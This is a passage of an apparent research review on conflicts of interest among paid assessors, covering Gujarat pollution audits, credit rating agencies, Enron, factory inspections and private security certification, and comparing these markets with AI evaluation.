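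Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants still under the old rules. Nobody had warned those plants' auditors that this might happen. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution, which few studies of auditing can do.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for suspended dust, and that 73 per cent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the backchecks, only 19 per cent of plants were in that band and 59 per cent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of the true readings were within the legal limit, compared with nearly 85 per cent of the auditors' readings.

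Duflo and her co-authors conclude that auditors were inventing figures, and preferred ones that looked compliant without looking too good. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the backchecks did not. If factories had been cleaning up exactly as much as the law demands, the backchecks would have clustered there too.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 percentage points to roughly five. Auditors under the old rules had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the new rules removed about 70 per cent of that understatement. They did not end dishonesty, however, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of the treated plants in the suspicious band for dust, where the backchecks found 14 per cent.

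Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired it themselves. This rules out the explanation that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. A regulator also could not have solved the problem by finding and expelling dishonest firms, because many firms' honesty depended on the terms on which they worked.

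### Did the factories become cleaner?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

How the regulator punished plants explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was just over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. An accurate report was therefore a risk mainly to the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cut their pollution. Better audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

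The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because those plants had long records of violations and their other measurements were also far above average. A plant that expects a truthful auditor can also try to avoid scrutiny by not having an audit. Roughly three in ten plants in the sample filed no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it.

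The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and equipment to reduce pollution, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive and warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

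The experiment is often relevant to proposals to end clients' control over auditors' pay, but it did not test that change alone, because every treated plant received all the changes together. The experiment had too few plants to test each change on a separate group and still get a meaningful result.

They also doubted that some parts would work on their own. A central pool does little if the plant can still choose its auditor, because it will look for a lenient one. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements. Without backchecks, an auditor can keep the extra money from a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. And backchecks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately while they still need a reputation for leniency to win work.

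Auditors learned at the start of the second year that accuracy would affect their pay, and the pollution they reported at treated plants immediately rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed.

There is also weaker evidence on the effect of backchecks. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently been backchecked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had previously had no reason to expect checks. This is consistent with auditors responding to the risk of being caught. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of the central pool or random assignment, which removed the client's power over its auditor. The trial is therefore strong evidence for a combination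 of independent selection, adequate pay and verification, but it does not prove that a central fund by itself makes auditors honest.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay its debts, with AAA as the best grade. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years the two rivals rated the same bonds under different payment models.

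*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. An improving economy or healthier companies cannot easily explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

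Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This is the pattern we would expect from a conflict of interest. The average ratings increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974.

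However, S&P may have been too pessimistic when investors paid it, so its higher ratings were not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes at Moody's and S&P and compared ratings with later defaults. After an agency began to charge issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of an agency that still charged investors. The paper interprets the higher ratings as more informative.

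The two results are compatible, because issuers' money might have paid for better analysis while also pushing the average grade upwards. The bond studies have no equivalent of the Gujarat backchecks. A single default does not show whether the earlier rating was dishonest, mistaken or a sensible judgement followed by bad luck.

Investors have interests of their own, so having them pay for credit ratings again would not guarantee neutrality. An investor who holds a bond may want a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply may want a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants acting as raters shifted their ratings according to their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the result. The researchers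 call their evidence preliminary. In a study more favourable to investor payment, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers, and found Rapid Ratings timelier and more accurate.

### Better ratings for better customers

The stakes were much higher in the market for structured debt, where banks bundle mortgages or other loans and sell claims on the repayments in slices, or tranches, with different levels of risk. In 2007 and 2008, the rating agencies downgraded thousands of these securities, some by as many as ten steps on the rating scale.

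Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, asked whether Moody's, S&P and Fitch had rated their most valuable customers more favorably. They studied 672 deals issued between 1999 and 2011, most of them European. More than one agency often rated the same deal, so they had 1,404 pairs of deals and agencies. For each pair, they knew how much rating business the issuer had given the agency.

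They first combined the ratings of all the tranches in a deal into one number. For each grade, they calculated the average extra interest that investors demanded on securities, then averaged these premiums across the deal, weighted by tranche size. A low number means that the agency judged the deal to be safe. They then adjusted for differences in actual risk, such as late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves and guarantees. They also adjusted for lasting differences between issuers, so that a bank with generally better loans would not appear to be receiving favours.

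The agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. When an issuer and an agency shared one standard deviation more business, the number was lower by 41 per cent of its average value. All three agencies showed the pattern. It was stronger for complex deals with many tranches, which outsiders would find hardest to check. It was also stronger during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006, when few borrowers were defaulting and a generous rating carried little immediate risk to an agency's reputation.

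This is still a correlation, and the data do not cleanly separate two explanations for it. An agency may have bent its judgement to reward good customers, but issuers may also have taken more of their business to whichever agency already viewed their deals favourably. This opinion shopping could produce the correlation even if every agency were sincere. A rule against favours would help only with the first problem.

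Documents from S&P suggest that commercial concerns entered the rating process. In its case against the agency, the US Justice Department quoted an internal memorandum of July 2004 in which S&P recognised a role for "Client Value Managers", who managed its commercial relationships with issuers, in discussions of rating criteria. The memorandum does not prove that these managers changed any particular rating, but a firm that wanted to keep sales separate from judgement would have been unlikely to consult them.

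### More agencies, higher grades

For decades Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating industry, and legislators and regulators called for more competition. Fitch then grew into a serious third agency. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened to the two incumbents' ratings as Fitch grew.

The quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings fell. The two agencies awarded higher grades, and those grades corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and were less useful for predicting which borrowers would default. These findings fit the previous section's model of clients picking the mildest auditor, and they count against the hope that rival agencies would compete to be the most trustworthy.

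However, Fitch did not gain its customers at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons. New competitors have also differed in their effects. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch had gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, had done so, even though DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient. It also found that greater pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition between auditors can therefore do harm, but how much may depend on which competitors enter the market and how much pressure regulators apply.

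### Andersen, Enron and the consulting business

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other services. Enron used partnerships and other legal entities to keep losses and debts out of its accounts, and Andersen approved those accounts. Enron corrected several years of figures in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

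Andersen employees had meanwhile destroyed documents about their work for Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had almost no staff left.

Many people concluded that auditors should not sell consulting to the companies they audit, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 severely restricted the practice in the United States. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says this part of the system seems to be working so far. It contrasts accounting firms with rating agencies, which can still earn a lot from other services. In 2015, Moody's reported revenue of $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from analytics.

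The Enron case cannot show how much Andersen's consulting work affected its audits. The audit fee alone was large enough to make Enron a client worth keeping, and Andersen's local partners had worked closely with Enron's managers for years. Thousands of other companies bought consulting from their auditors at the time without a comparable disaster.

Researchers still disagree about consulting fees, partly because studies of larger numbers of companies have reached different results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies which bought relatively more of these services were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which may be a sign that managers had adjusted the figures and the auditor had let them. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond,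 Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link, among companies in financial distress, between such fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might not survive.

The type of service may explain part of the disagreement. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that had to correct their published accounts. Companies that had paid their auditors to design financial information systems were not significantly more likely to need corrections. Those that had bought miscellaneous services from them were somewhat more likely to, and those that had bought tax advice were less likely to. The tax result may arise because auditors who handle a company's taxes learn things that help with the audit.

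These studies also measure audit quality in different ways, none of them close to direct. Profits just above a forecast may be genuine, a distressed company may recover, and false accounts that nobody discovers are never corrected. This evidence doesn't support a flat claim that consulting fees corrupt audits. It also can't show that the fees are harmless, because the data leave out cases in which an auditor successfully helped to hide a problem.

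### Factory inspections for global brands

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The auditors sometimes miss obvious dangers. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions.

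Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what influences these reports, using a large auditing company's records of 16,795 inspections at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two inspections, so the researchers could compare reports on the same factory instead of comparing good factories with bad ones.

Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded about 0.6 fewer, or 8 per cent less, when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand that bought its goods. The brand nearly always decided who would pay and, according to the researchers' interviews, did not base this on how well the factory behaved. This makes it less likely that auditors recorded fewer violations because the factories that paid were better.

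The effect looks small compared with the one in Gujarat, perhaps because of the setting. The factories mostly did not decide whether to be inspected and probably had little say over who inspected them. The brands also used the reports and had reputations to protect, so an auditing company that became known for missing violations risked losing their business. If so, 8 per cent may be roughly the effect of payment when the audited party has few other powers over its auditor. The figure is also an average across all kinds of violation, and a single unreported violation can be as serious as a locked exit.

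Familiarity had a similar but weaker effect. Auditors recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when at least one team member had inspected the factory before. Short and her co-authors suggest that returning auditors may grow friendly with managers or keep looking at problems they already know about. Bribery is another possibility. The records do not show which explanation is right.

Audit teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses were associated with as large a difference as who paid. The courses taught practical skills such as how to detect manipulated payrolls. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although the gains shrank as experience grew. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than teams that included women.

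These results matter for reform because they concern how well auditors inspect, and a fully independent auditor can still inspect poorly. Changing who pays would not improve an auditor's ability to recognise a false payroll.

Factories also had fewer recorded violations with each successive audit. Auditors recorded 2.8 fewer in the fourth audit than in the first, a much larger change than any of the others. The factories may really have improved, since audits are meant to get problems fixed. They may also have learned what auditors look for and how to hide it. Nobody went back to the factories to count the true violations, so the study does not show how much of the decline was real. Its result on payment is somewhat uncertain for the same reason.

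### Causes, correlations and honest paid auditors

Only the Gujarat trial randomly assigned the auditors' terms. Its main comparison, the only one that supports a firm causal claim, showed that the complete package of changes made auditors more truthful and led the worst polluters to discharge less. Reported pollution also jumped when incentive pay began, but that part of the experiment shows only a correlation in time.

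S&P's switch to issuer payment is the next strongest evidence. Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's rules out most other explanations for the rise in ratings, but S&P chose when to switch, and it could have changed its methods at the same time in a way that affected the riskier bonds. There is therefore fairly good evidence that issuer payment raised ratings, but not that it made them less accurate. The factory study is correlational but careful, and its repeated inspections of the same sites strengthen it. The findings on valuable rating customers, Fitch's growth and consulting fees are also correlational, and they are easier to explain in other ways.

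Auditors paid by their clients have performed well in some settings. In the 1970s, issuer-paid rating agencies predicted corporate defaults better than investor-paid ones. As the previous section described, financial auditors were more willing to issue warnings about large distressed clients than about small ones. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more under the old rules.

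Defaults and bankruptcies are public, and anyone can compare them with the auditor's earlier report, so an auditor who reports favorably on a failing company is likely to be found out. Auditors performed worst where that could not happen, as with the complex mortgage deals of the boom years, or in Gujarat before anyone rechecked the factories' emissions.

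## What did the market for private security do to public debate about security?

Pollution auditors and rating agencies answer questions that others set, such as how much dust leaves a chimney or how likely a borrower is to default. Paid experts may also influence which questions people ask. Scholars of international relations have studied this possibility in the market for private security, where companies that guard people and property also advise their clients on which threats to fear.

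Private military and security companies guard buildings and convoys, train soldiers, run supply lines, analyse intelligence and assess risks. About 80 per cent of their customers are individuals and businesses, according to Krahmann (2012) in *Private Military and Security Companies, Territoriality and the Transformation of Western Security*. The others include governments, aid organisations and international bodies. In 2009, the American military employed 155,000 contractors in Iraq, slightly more than the number of foreign soldiers there, though only 25,000 to 30,000 of the contractors carried arms. Figures for the whole industry are much less reliable. Leander (2009), in *Commercial Security Practices*, describes them as closer to "wild guesses", because nobody agrees on what counts as part of the industry, and companies and states are reluctant to supply data.

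### Advice from the people who sell the guards

Most early discussions of private security companies' power were about who decides to use force, and whether that is still the state. In *The power to construct international security*, Leander (2005) argued in three steps that these discussions overlooked the companies' power to shape how people understand security.

Leander first considers how the agenda is set. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had argued that people exercise power both by deciding issues and by determining which issues come up for decision. A company that a government hires to gather intelligence and assess threats helps set the agenda. According to a summary of Leander's article by GSDRC, a research service on international development, companies can in this way raise security concerns where none existed before.

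Next, Leander argues that companies affect what their clients want. She draws on the theorist Steven Lukes, who held that power includes the ability to shape other people's preferences. Companies lobby officials, advise ministries and train armed forces. The lobbying is mostly about contracts, but it also changes how officials understand their interests and the responses available to them. Even technical training encourages students to interpret threats in a certain way.

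The last step is a change in who counts as an expert. As governments rely more on companies, discussion of security moves out of public bodies, and the officials and civic groups who might question a military answer take less part in it. Private specialists help write strategies and even the criteria for evaluating them. Their prominence makes security look like a military and technical matter, which in turn makes them seem the right people to ask. Leander calls this "structural power", a term she bases on the work of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Unlike lobbying, it does not depend on companies trying to persuade anyone.

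Leander claims only that companies influence what governments think, not that they can dictate it. Even influence is difficult to demonstrate. Krahmann (2008), in *Security*, gives the example of KBR, an American contractor that the US government paid in the early 1990s to evaluate the outsourcing of military logistics and later awarded the logistics contract. KBR clearly had a conflict of interest, but the sequence does not show that a disinterested adviser would have recommended anything different. Krahmann acknowledges that such companies' effect on the government's demand for security is hard to establish because so much of their work is confidential. Four years after her original article, Leander wrote that most questions remained unanswered about how commercial security changes routine judgements of what counts as a threat.

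### What a market can sell

Economists call a good collective if suppliers cannot exclude people who have not paid for it and one person's use does not reduce the amount available to others. Krahmann argues that whether security is a collective good depends on what people mean by "security".

| Meaning of security | How to achieve it | Can the supplier exclude people? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Example |
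|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat exists | Prevention | No | No | Eradicating an infectious disease |
| A threat exists but is held off | Deterrence | Yes | No | A burglar alarm for a household |
| People survive a threat that has become real | Protection | Yes | Yes | A bulletproof vest |

A security company struggles to charge for prevention, since people who refuse to pay benefit anyway. It also struggles to prove that prevention worked, which matters when a contract ties the fee to performance. Krahmann therefore expects a commercial market to offer deterrence and protection, and to neglect the causes of threats. She also expects it to favour individual customers over whole communities, and to overstate the need for security. Security companies can make money by exaggerating threats, which governments may also do for political gain.

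Some of her examples fit this well. The American Security Industry Association listed 26 sectors of its market, from burglar alarms to computer security, and none involved prevention in her sense. In Iraq, contractors guarded their clients' employees, convoys and bases, while hardly anyone tried to reduce the number of small arms among the population.

Krahmann says these are illustrations and leaves the testing of her hypotheses to others. The Iraqi example also has another explanation. By her own account, the US Department of Defense had declared itself responsible only for protecting its own staff and the contractors who worked directly for it, so reconstruction companies had to hire guards. The market may have reinforced a narrow idea of security, but a government decision had already created much of the demand.

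In *Securing the City*, Rita Abrahamsen and Michael Williams (2007) study more ordinary companies, which provide guards, alarms and patrols in places such as Cape Town. They argue that people accept a private guard's authority partly because property law lets owners control who enters a building and appoint someone to enforce this. People have also come to regard security as a service for sale and a technique that specialists master, whether or not those specialists work for the state. Abrahamsen and Williams call this "a specific form of depoliticization", meaning that security loses its link with public authority.

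But they do not think private companies necessarily weaken the state. Companies often gain legitimacy by working with it. South Africa's government at first regarded the industry as largely illegitimate and possibly subversive, but within about a decade it was treating security companies as partners in keeping order. A state can thus help take security out of politics, and the clearest evidence of this comes from Britain.

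### Rules written by companies, governments and campaigners

In 2020 Berenike Prem, a political scientist at the University of Bremen, published a study of what happened to public debate when governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote rules for the industry together. Scholars call such bodies multi-stakeholder initiatives. Their supporters hope that they will make corporations more answerable to the public, and Prem tested this hope on three of them:

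- **The Montreux Document** (2008) restates what international law requires of states that hire, host or export private military companies, and adds a list of good practices. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work, in which companies, academics and NGOs took part through four expert meetings.
- **The International Code of Conduct** (2010) applies to the companies themselves, which promise to respect human rights. Since 2013 an association known as ICoCA has overseen it through certification, monitoring and complaints. NGOs sit on its board alongside governments and companies.
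- **PSC.1** (2012) is a management standard that turns the principles of the other two into criteria that an auditor can check.

Auditors have only a small part in this study. Prem examines how several kinds of member made rules together and does not compare auditors paid by the companies with auditors paid by someone else, so her findings offer little evidence on whether a certifier goes easy on its client. They concern how debate about an industry may change once standards and certificates become the accepted way of dealing with that industry, which is also a worry about AI evaluation.

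She distinguishes three forms of depoliticisation, adapted from the political scientists Matthew Wood and Matthew Flinders. Governmental depoliticisation occurs when a government distances itself from responsibility for decisions by handing them to independent or private bodies. Societal depoliticisation is a decline in public discussion, as campaigners, journalists and others stop raising an issue. Discursive depoliticisation is a narrowing of the way people talk about the issue, until one description of the problem and its solution excludes others. The three need not occur together. For example, NGOs might campaign loudly about a matter that ministers have delegated, or the public might keep discussing it in purely technical terms.

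Prem looked for each form by comparing the period before the initiatives with the period after them. She examined British policy for the first, counted NGO publications for the second, and for the third compared the wording of those publications with that of the three documents. She also interviewed seven NGO representatives who had taken part in at least one initiative.

### Britain's six options

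Britain began to consider regulating private military companies after a scandal over Sandline International, a British company that had delivered 35 tons of arms to Sierra Leone in breach of a United Nations embargo, allegedly with the government's approval. In 2002 the Foreign Office published a discussion paper with six options. The government could ban the companies' military activities abroad, or ban only recruitment for military service there. It could require a licence for each contract, or a general licence for each company. It could make companies register and give notice of the contracts they were bidding for, or leave the industry to regulate itself through a trade association.

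Few people favoured self-regulation on its own. The Foreign Office warned that it would not stop companies from damaging British interests, and a parliamentary committee strongly preferred licences. Then the government went to war in Iraq and the debate stalled. A Foreign Office unit set up to prepare new proposals in 2005 produced no legislation, and the talks that led to the Montreux Document began a year later.

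Before it consulted the public in 2009, the government announced that it wanted an industry code and higher international standards. It described the industry's role in the world as positive and legitimate, and said it did not want to overburden the industry. Respondents disagreed with one another, but the government kept to its plan. In 2012 it accepted PSC.1 as the basis for a national standard, on the recommendation of an industry group. It would influence companies mainly as a customer, by giving contracts to those that met the standard.

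Prem sees the international initiatives as a "smokescreen" that let ministers appear active while avoiding the costs of binding rules. She also cites reasons to doubt that the government would be an effective customer: officials find it hard to monitor contractors, may depend on particular companies, and sign long contracts that are hard to end.

The British record is good evidence that the government moved from considering licences to relying on standards, but weaker evidence that the initiatives caused the move. The war had derailed the debate three years before the Swiss talks began, and had made the government dependent on the companies it was thinking of licensing. Ministers also had practical objections, since British officials would have struggled to enforce licences in a war zone. After the financial crisis, ministers were also keen to protect a successful export industry. They might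 well have abandoned licensing even without a code to point to, though that would probably have been more embarrassing.

The Montreux Document did not require this outcome, since it restates duties that already bind states and encourages them to pass laws. Prem quotes the scholar Adam White, who finds it ironic that Britain may have used such a text as cover for doing less. She also accepts that Britain may be unusual, because British and American governments have been friendlier to privatisation than many in continental Europe.

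### Where did the campaigners go?

To study the second form, Prem collected everything that a group of NGOs had published on private military and security companies between 1998 and 2014. She refers to five organisations but names six. Amnesty International, Human Rights First and the International Committee of the Red Cross had joined at least one of the initiatives, while the Campaign Against Arms Trade, International Alert and War on Want had joined none.

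She found 148 publications, including seven from 2004, the year after the invasion of Iraq. In September 2007, guards working for the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, and the NGOs published 22 items the following year. Output stayed fairly stable until 2011, then fell to ten in 2012. Figures for part of 2014 suggested a further decline. Human Rights First wrote much less on the subject than before, and Amnesty International stopped actively campaigning on it.

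Prem's main explanation is that the NGOs had moved their effort into the code. Several had helped draft it and then worked on plans for its association. Attending meetings and following negotiations takes staff time, which even large NGOs have to ration. One NGO representative described time spent on the code as "arguably time not spent doing critical work" on the companies. Prem thinks the Montreux talks lacked this effect because occasional consultation takes much less work than a seat on a governing board.

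Working together also changed how the participants behaved. Interviewees told Prem that members had to treat one another with respect and look for compromises, and several stressed that they needed to preserve trust, which a public campaign against the industry could have damaged. Members still disagreed, but now did so in meetings that outsiders rarely heard about. Prem points out that NGOs have further reasons to be restrained, because some hire private guards to protect their own staff, and some receive money from governments that employ the same companies.

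A simpler explanation for the fall in publications is that American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, just before the drop, and the companies became less newsworthy. Prem acknowledges this, but replies that the NGOs had shifted their attention to regulation rather than lost interest. That may be true of the organisations that joined the code, but it does not show how much they would have published without the code.

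The organisations that stayed outside provide a better test. The withdrawal from Iraq affected the news for everyone, so if it fully explained the decline, their output should have fallen too. War on Want's did not, and Prem reports that coverage by outsiders was stable or rising. This supports her account, but the NGOs chose whether to take part, and a group that rejects the industry on principle is more likely both to refuse a seat on the association's board and to keep campaigning after news coverage declines.

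The NGOs also published fewer than nine items a year between them on average, so one employee's departure or one cancelled report could visibly change the total. They were still publishing more in 2012 (ten items) than in 2004 (seven). The timing does not entirely fit Prem's explanation either, because NGOs were already helping to draft the code before September 2010, when their output was still high. If work on the code displaced campaigning, it seems to have done so only when the more demanding work of creating the association began. Prem's interviews make it plausible that participation absorbed time and softened criticism, but her counts cannot show how much of the decline it caused.

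### From torture to "undesirable events"

Prem's third comparison concerns language. The NGOs had asked basic questions about the industry: whether companies made local people as well as clients safer, whether courts and parliaments controlled them, what they did to the state's monopoly on force, and whether anything beyond profit justified their role. They wrote of torture, abuse and "wanton violence". PSC.1 instead refers to an "undesirable or disruptive event" that a company can minimise and manage. Much of the three documents covers practical matters such as vetting staff, training subcontractors and storing weapons.

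More radical policies also dropped out of the debate. NGOs had called for licences subject to prior parliamentary scrutiny and a ban on some activities. In the United States, a bill named the Stop Outsourcing Security Act would have returned tasks such as training troops and guarding convoys to the government. The three initiatives were based on the assumption that companies would keep doing such work, and aimed to improve how they did it. The code's opening says that the companies "play an important role" in protecting their clients. A United Nations working group on mercenaries, which had wanted to ban the companies altogether, lost most of its influence on the subject.

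However, a management standard and a campaign report serve different purposes and would probably use different words even if public debate had not changed. Omitting a question from a standard also does not stop people from debating it. To show that debate had narrowed, a researcher would need to compare similar texts from before and after the initiatives, such as newspaper articles or parliamentary speeches. Prem's comparison shows convincingly which questions the three documents left out, but it is less convincing on whether people stopped asking them elsewhere.

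The organisers of the Montreux talks also had a principled reason for leaving out whether the companies should exist. The laws of war bind everyone on a battlefield, whether or not they ought to be there, and states that disagreed about the industry's legitimacy could still agree on a document that took no position on it. This also made the document useful to governments that did not want to discuss legitimacy at all. *Repositioning of war*, published in 2025, argues that the ambiguous way these companies describe their work is changing the place of war among the institutions of the modern state.

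### The case for the codes

Defenders of the codes can reply that Prem compares them with a licensing system that Britain never adopted. After Nisour Square, the more realistic alternative may have been no common rules at all. Leander, a critic of the industry, wrote in 2009 that companies still enjoyed a "culture of impunity", but saw the Montreux Document as a sign that governments were becoming more willing to end it. An international code can also cover a company wherever it works, while a national licence is hard to enforce abroad and applies only to companies within that country's reach.

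Supporters also reject the choice between voluntary and binding rules. An article republished by TRANSCEND, a peace research network, calls them "two sides of a coin". It argues that the Montreux Document addresses states and the code addresses companies, and that their founders conceived them as connected parts of one effort. The legal scholar Sorcha MacLeod has similarly described such arrangements as hybrids that combine market pressure with state authority (MacLeod, 2015). This defence is strongest where governments back the code with binding rules, but the British government adopted the standard for companies without the licences that many people had wanted to go with it.

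The certification system has grown since Prem's study. ICoCA's board heard in the second quarter of 2025 that the association had 170 members, 7 per cent more than at the start of the year, and that the number of certified companies had risen from 66 (ICoCA, 2026). To qualify, a company needs a certificate for at least one recognised standard from a certification body that the association accepts. According to ICoCA's *Enhancing Security Standards in Egypt* (2026), the most common standard for work on land is ISO 18788, which covers the management of security operations. As with other ISO standards, companies normally hire and pay the certifier themselves, so this is also a client-pays model. In addition to requiring certificates, ICoCA requires companies to report to it, visits sites and handles complaints.

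The association has also begun to address one of Prem's criticisms, that the rules were designed for the armed guards of Iraq and Afghanistan while companies were moving into drone surveillance and cyber operations. Its annual report (ICoCA, 2025) describes a workshop that year and a partnership with the group ICT4Peace, both meant to bring technology standards into its work. These are early steps, reported by the association itself.

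Growth in membership shows that companies want to belong, perhaps because clients ask for it, but not that their guards treat people better. *Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019) examines the more important question of whether audits and certificates make companies accept respect for human rights as their own responsibility. Wallace (2017) examines whether the association's complaints procedure gives victims a remedy that meets international human rights law. A company can hold a valid certificate without accepting that responsibility, and its victims can still lack such a remedy. The Pakistani clothing factory likewise held a certificate when its workers died behind locked exits.

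A report by openDemocracy illustrates the gap between what security companies promise and what they do. It linked a group of companies to deaths during training in Somalia and possibly to attacks on civilians. At least one of them had signed the code, and so had promised to give victims access to a grievance procedure. The reporter asked the companies what they had done about this, and described "continuing gaps in accountability". One case cannot show how common the problem is.

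The number of complaints would not show whether certification reduces abuse. A low number might mean that guards rarely abuse anyone, or that people in a war zone don't know they can complain to an association in Geneva. A better test would compare abuses by certified and uncertified companies doing similar work in the same places. Investigators would gather evidence from local people and not rely on the companies' own reports.

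## How far do audit markets and private security resemble AI evaluation?

Private security companies resemble both AI evaluators and AI developers. Like evaluators, they sell expert knowledge of a threat and help decide what counts as one. Like developers, they do risky work and may point to a certificate from an auditor they chose and paid. Evidence for one comparison has little bearing on the other.

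### Evaluators as security companies

Leander argued that companies that assess threats help set the agenda. AI evaluators have a similar influence, because the tests they design affect which dangers appear in a developer's risk report. Irregular, a start-up that tests unreleased models for hacking ability, built one test around a malicious employee who wants to steal a company's data. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its customers and staff had identified this as an important risk. Its investors see such influence as an asset. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia as writing that Irregular's access puts it "at the epicenter of the conversation around responsible deployment".

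Krahmann expected a commercial market to neglect some kinds of security, and AI verification shows signs of a similar gap. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticizes plans for verifying AI for concentrating on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It calls for more attention to everyday uses, such as screening job applicants, where the same model may do different kinds of harm. But the market may not have caused this gap, since many donors and lawmakers also care most about catastrophes.

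Private security companies and AI evaluators differ in what their clients want to hear. A security company's client is the person under threat, who buys more guards when frightened, whereas an AI evaluator's client is the possible source of the danger and would usually prefer reassurance. Leander's work therefore gives reason to expect evaluators to influence which dangers people discuss, but not to expect them to exaggerate those dangers.

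### Developers as security companies

Prem's study is relevant to the comparison with private security. Once audits of AI developers become routine, governments might accept them in place of licences, as Britain did with security companies, and campaigners might spend less time on public criticism. But most AI evaluations do not yet lead to a certificate, so these risks apply more to a market that may develop than to the present one.

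Neither comparison shows whether paid assessors are lenient. The evidence for that comes from Gujarat's factories, credit ratings and clothing suppliers.

### Four markets side by side

The table covers the certification of security companies and leaves out the advice those companies sell, which usually has no outside check.

| Feature | Financial audit | Credit rating | Private security (certification) | AI evaluation |
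|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The audited company | Usually the borrower | The security company | The developer usually chooses; developers, donors or governments pay |
| Who relies on the result | Investors and lenders | Investors and some regulators | Clients, including governments | Developers deciding on a release; others to an unclear extent |
| Buyers and sellers | Thousands of buyers; four firms dominate | Thousands of buyers; three agencies dominate | 170 companies in the main association; number of certifiers not established | Fewer than ten serious frontier developers; few evaluators |
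| Agreed standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | Each agency has its own methods | PSC.1 and ISO 18788 | None for acceptable risk; AEF-1 covers working conditions |
| Do errors come to light? | Often, if the company fails or corrects its accounts | Often, since defaults are public | Hard to know, especially in war zones | Sometimes after release; less often for internal systems |
| Liability | Lawsuits and fines, but limited duties to outsiders | Large settlements, years after the 2008 crisis | Certifiers' duty to victims not established | Largely untested |
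| Licensing | Compulsory | Official registration | The association decides which certifiers to accept | None compulsory so far; some American states are creating schemes |
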